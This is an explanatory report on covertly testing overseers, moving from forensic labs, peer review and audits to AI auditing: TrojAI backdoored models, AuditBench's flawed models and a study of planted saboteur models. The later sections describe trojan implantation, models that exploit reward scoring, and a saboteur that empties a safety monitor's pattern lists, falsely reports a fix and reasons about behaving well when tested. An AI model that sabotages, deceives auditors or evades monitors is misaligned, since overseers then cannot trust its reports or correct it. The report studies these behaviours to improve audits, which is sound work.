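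From 2011, the government required manufacturers to have products tested in recognised laboratories and certified by independent bodies. This dealt with the weakness GAO had exposed, because someone other than the manufacturer now had to examine the product. But it also created private overseers paid by the manufacturers. The programme now has some certified products retested every year.

### Weak targets and false identities

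GAO often chose targets where it expected the checks to be weak. It picked ethics boards with light paperwork, asked for radioactive material just below the threshold for stricter controls, and applied for health insurance when applicants could vouch for their own income. Congressional committees requested several of the investigations because they suspected a problem.

Testing only the boards with the lightest paperwork can greatly raise the chance of finding a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 ethics boards would approve a dangerous study, and that all 10 are among the 20 with the lightest paperwork. A tester who picks three boards at random has a 27% chance of getting at least one approval if they pick from all 100, and an 89% chance if they pick from the 20. A headline reporting an approval would look the same in either case.

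There is still a good argument for choosing weak targets, because a dishonest applicant would do the same and needs only one approval. Where companies can choose their reviewer, the laxest reviewer may matter more than the average one, because the worst cases will tend to go there. GAO's method is a sensible way to look for that reviewer. It cannot show whether a reviewer that passed the test was careful or lucky, or how a typical reviewer performs, which would require a random sample.

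GAO's reliance on false identities also limited what it could test. Its investigators avoided telephone calls and meetings with the ethics boards, which Kutz admits would have revealed their lack of expertise. GAO would therefore have struggled to test an overseer that insists on meeting applicants. And when an agency such as the NRC refuses a fictitious company, the refusal may show that the agency checks who applicants are, but not whether it could spot a dangerous plan from a real company.

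A tester can avoid most of these problems by recruiting a genuine applicant. If a real hospital had submitted the same dangerous protocol under one of its own surgeons' names, the boards would have had no forged licence to find, and their decisions would have depended only on how well they judged the study.

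## Blind laboratory samples and controlled experiments on reviewers

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence for the city's police, has given its own analysts blind proficiency tests since 2015. These tests are samples with a known answer, disguised as routine work. The center borrows the names of real police officers for them, which avoids the problem of false identities. Forensic laboratories normally rely on announced tests, which they need for accreditation. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) claimed that analysts in every crime laboratory in the country knew when they were being tested.

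### How Houston disguises its samples

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the centre's quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, prepares planted cases. Its staff first studied how the police package evidence, how they word their requests and which offences are typical. For each planted case, the staff take a suspect's name from a fake-name website and an address from an online map, and generate an incident number in the police records system. They then hand in the item at the police property room, where it gets the same barcode label as real evidence. The request for analysis appears to come from an officer who has agreed to this. Staff brief the officer in case an analyst calls with a question.

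The contents need as much care as the paperwork. For drunk-driving cases, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and put the tubes in the kits that police use. For drug cases, they first used drugs from a laboratory supplier, but analysts noticed that these did not look like the drugs sold in Houston. Staff now use seized drugs that the police were going to destroy.

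For fingerprint cases, staff volunteers leave their prints on objects, and the local fingerprint database lists them under aliases. State and federal databases list them under their real names, so the planted cases involve only burglaries and other nonviolent crimes, for which the laboratory searches only the local database. The laboratory also compares DNA profiles with an internal list, which keeps the planted ones out of the national DNA database.

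Analysts still recognised some of the tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the staff who filled them in began to write messily or with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits arrived at the same time with consecutive case numbers. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar where nobody using it would have held it. Another examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

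To learn about such slips, the centre gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Their explanations help staff improve the next samples. But the reward encourages analysts to look for tests, and Hundl and colleagues say it made the analysts unusually alert to the programme. Some analysts may recognise a test without reporting it, so the counts below are minimums.

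| Type of work | Planted cases completed, 2015–2018 | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs in blood or urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

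Analysts recognised 51 of these 861 cases, or about 6%, as planted. That is a good result given that they handle similar evidence every day, but the rate varies a lot between sections. In the drugs section, two analysts who worked near each other once received portions of the same sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. Supervisors now give planted drug cases to analysts who don't sit next to each other.

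By 2018, the centre aimed for planted cases to equal 5% of each section's completed work, which meant about 30 drug cases and 14 blood or urine cases a month. The first 400 blood tubes cost about $16,000. Materials for most other sections cost little, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that running such a programme takes at least two full-time staff.

### What an error rate of zero means

The centre submitted 973 planted cases by the end of 2018, and its analysts completed 901 of them. These include 40 firearms cases in which the examiners knew they were taking part in a check. Hundl and colleagues report that the analysts completed all 901 satisfactorily.

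Excluding the 40 firearms checks and the 51 recognised cases leaves 810 cases with no errors. If the cases were independent, the centre could be 95% confident that its overall error rate on such cases was below 0.4%. The figures for individual sections are much less certain. The absence of errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 13% in the firearms section, which had only 22 unrecognised cases, and up to 17% in the DNA section, which had 16.

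The result also depends on what the centre counts as satisfactory. When an analyst found no fingerprints on an object that a volunteer had handled, the centre still passed the case if the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order. It also passed the examiner if a database search failed to list the volunteer among the possible matches. Both rules are fair to the staff, because prints don't always survive and examiners don't control the software. But a burglar's prints would have gone unidentified in either case, so a government that wants to know how often the whole process fails should count both as misses.

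Inconclusive answers raise the same problem. *Blind testing in firearms*, which covers the firearms section up to June 2021, reports 51 planted cases and no unsatisfactory results. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the items were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns. Admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, but a tester who counts "inconclusive" as correct will overstate how much examiners can detect.

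At least one case that passed contained a clear mistake. The form for one planted drug sample had a box ticked for fingerprint work on the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both missed it and analysed the drug first, so the fingerprint work could no longer be done as requested. The case still passed because it required only that they identify the drug correctly. The centre added a third check of the box. An announced drug test would probably not have exposed this mistake, because it would have tested only the analysis.

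Some of the unexpected results were the testers' fault. One cocaine sample contained methamphetamine because staff had contaminated it while preparing it. A cigarette dipped in PCP contained too little of the drug for the laboratory to detect. Testers therefore need to be able to recheck a planted item after an apparent miss, as the centre's supervisor did with the cigarette.

The blood-alcohol tests avoid another common weakness by including sound cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the 317 samples planted up to July 2018 contained no alcohol. The other 228 each had one of five concentrations, the lowest being 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas. Samples close to the limit are especially useful because a small measuring error can put the result on the wrong side of it.

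### Announced and blind tests compared

Announced tests can overstate a laboratory's performance. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it measures routine samples only once. If a single measurement has a typical error of 10%, the average of four independent measurements has a typical error of 5%. Some laboratories reportedly stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test arrives. Test samples may also be easier to analyze than those in real casework.

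Studies from the 1970s and 1980s suggest that laboratories' results on announced and blind samples could differ greatly. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 that sent laboratories both announced samples and blind ones made to look routine. The laboratories produced more false negatives and more false positives on the blind samples.

Between 1972 and 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tested 13 drug laboratories by sending them prepared urine samples disguised as samples from methadone clinic patients. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, report that the laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% on samples containing barbiturates and from 19% to 100% on samples containing amphetamines. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. The ranges show how bad routine work could be, but they don't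 measure the gap between blind and announced results. Methods have improved greatly since then, so today's laboratories would not necessarily do as badly.

Houston's results are compatible with a small gap or none, at least for a well-run laboratory that knows it may be tested at any time. But the centre began blind testing voluntarily, and laboratories that would do badly are less likely to volunteer. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues for using blind tests to establish how reliable forensic methods are, which courts still have little evidence about.

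### Blind specimens in workplace drug tests

The US Department of Transportation requires drug tests for truck drivers, pilots and other transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs. From the start of the programme in 1988, employers or the firms that ran testing for them also had to check the laboratories by sending them some urine specimens with known contents, labelled with the name of a fictitious donor. The Department later cut the share of these blind specimens from 3% to 1%, and abolished the requirement from January 2018.

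The Department's main reason for ending the use of blind specimens, according to its final rule (Federal Register, 2017), was that they had not produced one false positive, meaning a report of drugs in a clean specimen, in more than 25 years. The Department also wanted to save employers money and effort. Laboratories would still face regular government inspections and quarterly announced tests, and a worker who disputed a result could have the other half of the specimen tested.

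Twenty-five of the public comments on the proposal addressed blind specimens, and ten of them, including some from trade unions and laboratory businesses, wanted to keep the requirement. They made three main arguments:

- The record of no false positives did not show how often laboratories had missed drugs that were present.
- Blind specimens might give laboratories a reason to stay careful, much as random drug tests do for workers.
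- Laboratories were about to start testing for four more opioids, so new errors were possible.

The Department called the concerns about missed drugs and lost deterrence speculative, because nobody had supplied data. It added that an apparent miss might be the fault of whoever made the blind specimen or let it expire. This can happen, as it did with Houston's PCP cigarette, but the Houston case also shows that a tester can investigate an unexpected result.

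The lack of data is a weak argument for ending the tests, because the tests could have provided that data. Under the old rules, an employer had to report a false positive to the Department, but only had to raise a missed drug with the laboratory. The Department therefore had reason to be confident about false positives but little basis for an opinion about missed drugs.

The remaining safeguards have the same imbalance. A worker wrongly accused of taking drugs has good reason to ask for a second test, but a worker whose drug use the laboratory missed will stay quiet. The announced tests include samples with drugs, but they measure how well a laboratory can do when it knows it is being tested. The Department may still have been right that the benefit was too small to justify the cost, but it could have settled the question more convincingly by first collecting a few years of results on missed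 drugs.

### Errors planted in scientific papers

Laboratories mostly look for things an instrument can measure. A reviewer of a scientific paper judges whether the methods support the conclusions, which is closer to a regulator's work. Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers, and most reviewers missed most of the errors.

In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned a report. The reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

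Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). Some reviewers received training between papers, either in person or from a self-study package, but it had only a slight effect.

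A journal that uses several reviewers could catch more errors than these averages suggest, depending on how much the reviewers' findings overlap. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each error, two reviewers together would find 44% of the errors and three would find 58%. But if every reviewer found the same two errors out of eight, extra reviewers would add nothing. Real reviewers are somewhere in between. In all three papers in Schroter's experiment, the error that reviewers found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments.

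The averages may also understate how many errors reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the others. Even so, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the rest. More than 60% of them identified the biased assignment, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. A tester who cares only about the final decision should therefore plant one serious flaw per case. Planting many reveals more about what reviewers overlook, but good journals don't typically receive papers with nine major errors.

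Godlee's experiment also tested whether reviewers behave differently when they know they are being studied. One group received the paper in the ordinary way, unaware that they were taking part in research, and found about as many weaknesses as the others. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans included a similar uninformed group in another trial and again found no apparent effect.

There are two plausible explanations for why this differs from the older laboratory results. A laboratory can easily improve its result by repeating a measurement, whereas extra effort may not help a reviewer who doesn't understand the statistics. The informed reviewers may also have known that someone was studying peer review but not suspected that the paper contained planted errors. The trials therefore don't show that announcing a test to reviewers would be harmless.

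#### A spoof paper sent to 304 journals

John Bohannon, a journalist working for *Science*, tested whole journals by sending versions of a seriously flawed paper about a supposed cancer drug to 304 of them between January and August 2013. The journals were free to read, and many charged authors a fee. Bohannon invented the paper's authors and their institutions. According to the extracts in Language Log's *The open access hoax and other failures of peer review*, he made them appear to come from the developing world so that editors would be less suspicious if they found no trace of them online.

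By the time Bohannon (2013) published *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, 157 journals had accepted his flawed paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of the decisions were acceptances. But the rejections overstate how often anyone detected the flaws. He reports that only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments recognising any of the scientific problems, and that editors accepted 16 of those 36 papers anyway, so at most 20 of the 98 rejections followed such comments. Some of the other editors may have rejected the paper because of its flaws without saying so, and others may have done so for unrelated reasons.

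Bohannon's test had no comparison group because he did not send the paper to any subscription journals, as Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013) point out in *Passing the test*. They write for *Biology Open*, one of the journals that rejected the paper, but their criticism is sound. The result shows that many journals in his sample would publish a bad paper, but not whether charging authors was the reason.

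### Errors planted in financial audits

In financial auditing, senior staff review the working papers in which junior staff record what they examined. Researchers have planted errors in such papers to see which ones the reviewers catch. The researchers usually distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong sum or a missing cross-reference, from conceptual errors, such as an audit test that doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

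Ramsay (1994), in *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance*, found that managers were better at finding conceptual errors, while the less experienced seniors were better at finding mechanical ones. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, had auditors who specialised in either banking or health care review working papers from both industries. The auditors were better at detecting errors in the industry they knew.

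A single detection rate for an audit firm would hide both differences. A tester who planted only arithmetic slips would learn mostly about the seniors, and one who planted only bank cases would learn little about the firm's work for hospitals. However, the auditors in these experiments knew they were in a study and worked without the deadlines and clients of a real audit, so the comparisons between groups are more informative than the exact detection rates.

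### Why people miss rare violations

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This matters for covert tests because planting violations makes them more common.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find target objects in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets.

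*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect in experts too, both trained radiologists and airport screeners. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that 125 recruits at the end of their training were better at detecting threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. Targets are even rarer in real searches. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a radiologist screening women for breast cancer in North America will find it in only three or four of every 1,000.

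People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter threshold for reporting, rather than because they perceive them less well. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets become rare, people report fewer real targets but also raise fewer false alarms, which is what a stricter threshold would produce.

For example, a searcher with a neutral threshold and a sensitivity, or d′, of 2.5 would miss 11% of targets and raise false alarms on 11% of harmless bags. If only the threshold changed, rising by 0.75, the searcher would be just as able to tell a target from a harmless object but would miss 31% of targets, and the false alarm rate would fall to about 2%.

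Raising the threshold can reduce the total number of mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 bags contain a threat, the neutral threshold produces about 105 false alarms and one miss, while the stricter one produces about 23 false alarms and three misses. The stricter threshold is sensible for a searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and it is the wrong choice only because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

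The threshold is only part of the explanation, because people also decide faster that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects in each image. Telling people to report more of their suspicions would not help them find targets they never look at. Some misses in laboratory tasks may also happen because people have pressed the "nothing there" button so often that they press it again before they can stop themselves.

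#### How planting can distort its own result

Frequent planting should raise detection because it makes violations less rare, so it can make an overseer look better than it normally is. Suppose that 10 of an overseer's 1,000 cases contain real violations and that it misses 30% of them, as in the 2005 experiment. A tester then adds 100 planted violations, so that 10% of cases contain violations, and the miss rate falls to 16%. The tester records a detection rate of 84%, although the normal rate is 70%.

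The 84% is valid for the test period, since the overseer should also be finding more of the real violations. It becomes misleading if the tester then stops planting, or uses the figure to describe an overseer that receives far fewer plants. A tester who wants to measure ordinary performance can plant rarely and combine many years of results. To improve performance, a tester can plant often and keep doing so, as airport software does when it inserts artificial threats into X-ray images.

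There is some evidence that the second approach works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on performance, raised detection of rare targets. The airport recruits also did better on rare threats after such a burst than before. But in the earlier experiments the bursts also raised false alarms, so they may have made people more willing to report a target without making them much better at recognising one.

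*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting images did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case. An authority that only wants fewer misses may do better to spend the money on a second reviewer, though it would not learn how many violations both reviewers miss.

In all of these experiments, people looked at images for seconds or minutes. The effect may be weaker for an overseer that spends weeks on each case and has to explain its verdict in writing. Such an overseer could still come to expect that nothing is wrong, especially if it has never found a serious violation.

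### Re-examination and changed pay in Gujarat

In an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested how much an authority could achieve by re-examining real cases and changing how it pays overseers, without planting any violations. Their new system combined random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool, follow-up checks and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. They also fixed the auditors' fee in advance, high enough to cover the cost of taking the readings.

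Under the old system, in which factories chose and paid their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported a factory as below the legal limit. Under the new one, roughly 6% did. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence that the old reports were false because of the auditors' incentives rather than incompetence.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The biggest polluters cut theirs the most, probably because the state pollution board tended to save its heaviest penalties for extreme violators, who had the most to lose from an honest report. The planted-error experiments on peer reviewers and auditors measured only whether they found errors, so the Gujarat experiment is better evidence that improving an overseer can change the behaviour of those it oversees.

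The experiment cannot show which of the changes was responsible, and any one of them might have been enough. Random assignment meant auditors couldn't lose a client, so they had less reason to please one. The re-examination gave them a reason to fear being caught, and the higher fee might have let honest auditors do the work properly. Comparing the two years hints at the effect of paying for accuracy, but auditors also had more experience of the new system by the second year.

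This matters for any government that could afford or enforce only part of the package. If central payment produced most of the effect, re-examining cases or planting violations without it might achieve little. To find out, researchers would need to assign some overseers only the new payment system, some only the checks, and some both.

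## AI models with implanted flaws as tests of auditors

The US government has built thousands of deliberately flawed AI models to test whether anyone could find the flaws. In 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI. IARPA wanted software that could detect tampering in models those agencies might buy or download. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 models. About half of them contained a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger.

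AI researchers have since built models with less mechanical flaws, such as a tendency to sabotage their developer's work, and asked human or AI auditors to find the flaws. These tests are the closest so far to what a government would need to test private AI regulators.

### Implanting a flaw and checking that it is there

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples, so its maker can give it a flaw by adding bad examples. Some of TrojAI's first models classified pictures of traffic signs. The makers pasted a small coloured shape onto some pictures of one sign and labelled them as a different sign. A model trained on these pictures classifies signs correctly except when that sign has the shape on it. In language models, the trigger for the flaw was a word or phrase. One of the later language models answered questions correctly but added an advertisement for an invented product when the trigger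 was present.

The maker can add the bad examples during the model's initial training or later by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. TrojAI trained its smaller models from scratch where it could, because this produced a more varied set of models that was harder to check. It fine-tuned all of its language models, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters, because training them from scratch would have cost too much. Anyone planting flaws in today's largest models would probably have to fine-tune them too.

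Implanting a flaw doesn't always work, so the maker has to confirm that the flaw appears when it should and that the model is otherwise normal. In one TrojAI round, a language model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time and the model still scored above 38% on a standard knowledge test. The programme also produced 28,235 models that were surplus or not accurate enough to use. When a flaw has no fixed trigger, the maker has to measure how often it appears across many situations and compare that rate with the original model's.

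Models that nobody had tampered with also caused problems, because they sometimes picked up shortcuts from their training data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. An attacker could exploit some of these "natural trojans" much like implanted ones, and they often caused detectors to raise false alarms. Such an alarm is false if the detector is meant to find tampering, but a regulator mostly wants to know whether the model is safe, and might be right to object to the model.

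### What TrojAI's detectors could find

In TrojAI, research teams submitted detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which ran it on offline machines against models the teams never saw. The teams could not examine these models by hand, so TrojAI tested automatic tools rather than human judgment.

Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they might have improved their scores by trial and error without getting better at finding trojans. NIST kept a set of models in reserve to check for this. In the round it examined most closely, detectors often did better on the models that teams had practised on than on the hidden models, but they did not do much better on the hidden models than on the reserve set.

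TrojAI's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector would give a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The best results in the early image rounds were a little above 0.9. Most of them came from trigger inversion, in which software works backwards from a model's outputs to find an input that would set off the misbehaviour.

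A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still miss many trojaned models. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for clean and trojaned models, it would catch about 73% of trojaned models while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. If false alarms had to be limited to 1% of clean models, it would catch only about a third of trojaned ones.

In the April 2024 language-model round, four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1, though NIST used only 12 hidden models. These trojans made a model recite a fixed sentence, and BAIT, one of the winning tools, used this to detect them. It tried every possible first word of a response and looked for one after which the model continued with unusual certainty.

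The programme's testers later ran the four perfect-scoring detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. A detector's perfect score on one kind of implant can therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a slightly different kind.

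Some implants were also easy to find for reasons unrelated to the flaw. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which appeared so often in fine-tuning that the model would complete it when given only the word "mercury". A detector could pick up this habit without knowing what the trigger did. The testers changed their method once they noticed the problem, which was similar to that of Houston's fake forms, where the handwriting was too neat for a police officer. Fine-tuning many models from one public original also makes detection easier, because a checker can compare each model with the original.

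Detectors also transferred poorly. Some teams' software did well in the image round it was built for and badly in the next, although at least one team's later submissions handled several rounds. Moving from images to language required a lot of new work. The final report describes trojans in today's large language models as an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores of 2024. According to the report, nobody can yet be sure of removing a trojan completely, so a tester who plants one should plan to delete the model afterwards rather than repair it.

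### Auditing games with people and with AI agents

TrojAI's teams knew what sort of flaw to look for, which a regulator often won't know. An auditing game is closer to a regulator's problem, because one team trains a flaw into an AI model and another looks for it without being told what it is.

In the best-known test of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a language model to exploit mistakes in the automated scoring that developers use during training. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective investigated the model, and three found it.

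Access seems to have mattered. According to the summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. The team that could only send the model questions and read its answers failed. But only one team worked under that restriction, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. If exactly one of four equally good teams was going to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be that one. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which may contain the bad examples.

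Human teams are expensive, so researchers soon began to use AI agents as auditors. These agents are language models that can question the model under investigation, use other tools on it and decide what to try next. Petri, one such tool from 2025, turns short written instructions into long conversations with the model and scores the results for worrying behaviour. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that earlier researchers had only a handful of flawed models on which to compare such agents, too few for general conclusions.

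### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available language model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret loyalty to a country, and there are four models for each behaviour.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour and the rest were ordinary. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. To confirm that each model had the behaviour, they tested it in 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out, and another AI model scored the responses from 0 to 10. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

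The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, instructed to find the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it had to submit ten guesses. An AI judge counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each audited model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

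With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the flawed model raw text to continue, instead of questions to answer, and used a second AI model to write many varied texts. When the agent had to write the texts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Access to 50 of the most suspicious Petri conversations lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%.

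The agent's success depended heavily on the flaw. With ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's conversations, the figures were 37 and 41. An auditor's average score can therefore depend as much on which flaws the tester picks as on how good the auditor is. An auditor that used both methods might find more flaws than one that used either alone.

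The agent's success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the flaw, especially when the agent had the best tool. With that tool, it succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents. Its overall success rate with the tool was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. The 14 behaviours and the original model were the same in both groups of models. Flaws were also harder to find in models trained more thoroughly to conceal them.

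Some tools produced useful clues when the researchers tested them on their own but didn't improve the agent's guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: the agent used the tool too little, could not tell the clues from the noise, or saw the clues but failed to draw the right conclusion. Giving a regulator better tools may likewise achieve little unless its staff can interpret the results.

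The success rates look better than a regulator's detection rate would because each run allowed ten guesses. A successful run may contain nine wrong accusations, and a regulator that sent developers such lists would soon lose their cooperation. All 56 models were flawed, so the experiment could not measure false alarms on sound models. An agent that always guessed the same ten common flaws would also have succeeded in some runs without investigating.

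AuditBench shows a major advantage of testing AI agents rather than human auditors. An agent can examine the same model repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, while a human would remember them. GAO's undercover tests of licensing and ethics boards never involved more than about two dozen submissions, whereas these researchers could run hundreds of tests for each tool. But runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so 896 runs provide much less evidence than 896 independent tests would.

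### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Before releasing a new model, Anthropic audits it for unintended behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. This is the closest thing so far to a planted-violation test of an audit that a developer actually uses.

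All five were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of the company's internal systems. The saboteurs learned from examples of sabotage in realistic internal tasks, and one of them also learned from invented documents that gave a motive. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, so that the monitor would detect nothing, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

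To confirm the flaws, the researchers gave the five models tasks kept out of the training. An AI judge found clear sabotage by all three saboteurs on internal coding tasks and none by the benign models. On most work unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs looked much like the others. Their scores on general ability tests were also similar, so an auditor could not identify them by looking for worse performance on ordinary work.

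Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, starting from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the paper who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and wrote that he would try hard to block a broad release. He put the chance for each benign model below 50%, though these models showed some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up.

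Five right answers are encouraging, but they are too few to establish a detection rate. Three catches out of three give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 100% for the detection rate. No false alarms on two benign models gives an interval of 0% to about 84% for the false-alarm rate. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

#### How the evidence disappeared

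Petri also writes a summary report and calculates average scores for each model. An auditor who relied only on these would have found just the most blatant of the three saboteurs. The other two had left plenty of evidence, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic, and the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned it. But the overall reports omitted it, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

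An average over many transcripts can hide a few terrible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benign model averages 3 out of 10 for bad behaviour across 1,000 transcripts. A saboteur that scores 10 in ten of its 1,000 transcripts and averages 3 in the rest has an overall average of 3.07. Bowman found the sabotage because he read the highest-scoring transcripts instead of relying on the averages.

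The averages were so uninformative partly because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in minor ways more often than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues say all three saboteurs would have stood out if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial versions. The benign models therefore made the automated audit look weaker than it might be in practice. A tester who plants flawed models needs benign ones that resemble the models the auditor normally sees.

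The automated audit collected the evidence, but it did not make it into the final report. A tester who saw only that report might have concluded that Petri needed better conversations, when the easier fix was to have someone read the worst transcripts.

Several features of the test made the saboteurs easier to catch. They sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more examples to find. They also behaved much the same whether or not someone might be auditing them. However, a model can sometimes tell that it is being audited. One saboteur's transcript includes reasoning about whether the situation was real or a test, and about behaving well to gain trust. In most planted tests, the tester has to worry only that the overseer will recognise the planted violation, but an AI model may also recognise the overseer.

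### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how an auditor's success depends on three resources: how far it can see inside the model, how many questions it can ask, and how large a detection program it can use. They trained thousands of small models for two of their three tasks, and for the third they used four large language models told either to lie or to answer truthfully. They did not implant hidden aims in any of these models.

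The most useful resource depended on the task. For the first task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, asking more questions helped most, provided the detection program was large enough to use the answers. Seeing inside the model added little, which makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the answers.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's answer to a different question. An auditor who saw only the final yes or no detected this no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5), however many questions it asked. Auditors did much better when they could see the model's internal calculations. A regulator that relies on answers passed along by the developer might therefore fail a test because its access is too limited, even if its staff did everything right.

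The third task was to detect lies by the language models. The table gives the average AUC across the four models.

| What the auditor could see | 100 example answers | 3,000 example answers |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The internal layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one internal layer helped more than seeing thirty times as many examples, and further layers added almost nothing on average. The benefit varied between models, so an access rule based on one model may allow too much or too little access to another.

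In AuditBench, by contrast, the best tools needed no internal access, and tools that read or altered a model's internal activity made almost no difference on some groups of models. One tool, which altered this activity to push the model towards honesty, cut the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. A likely reason for the difference is that Goyal and colleagues' detectors had learned from examples labelled as honest or dishonest, while the AuditBench agent had to interpret internal signals without such examples. A regulator looking for an unknown flaw usually has no labelled examples either.

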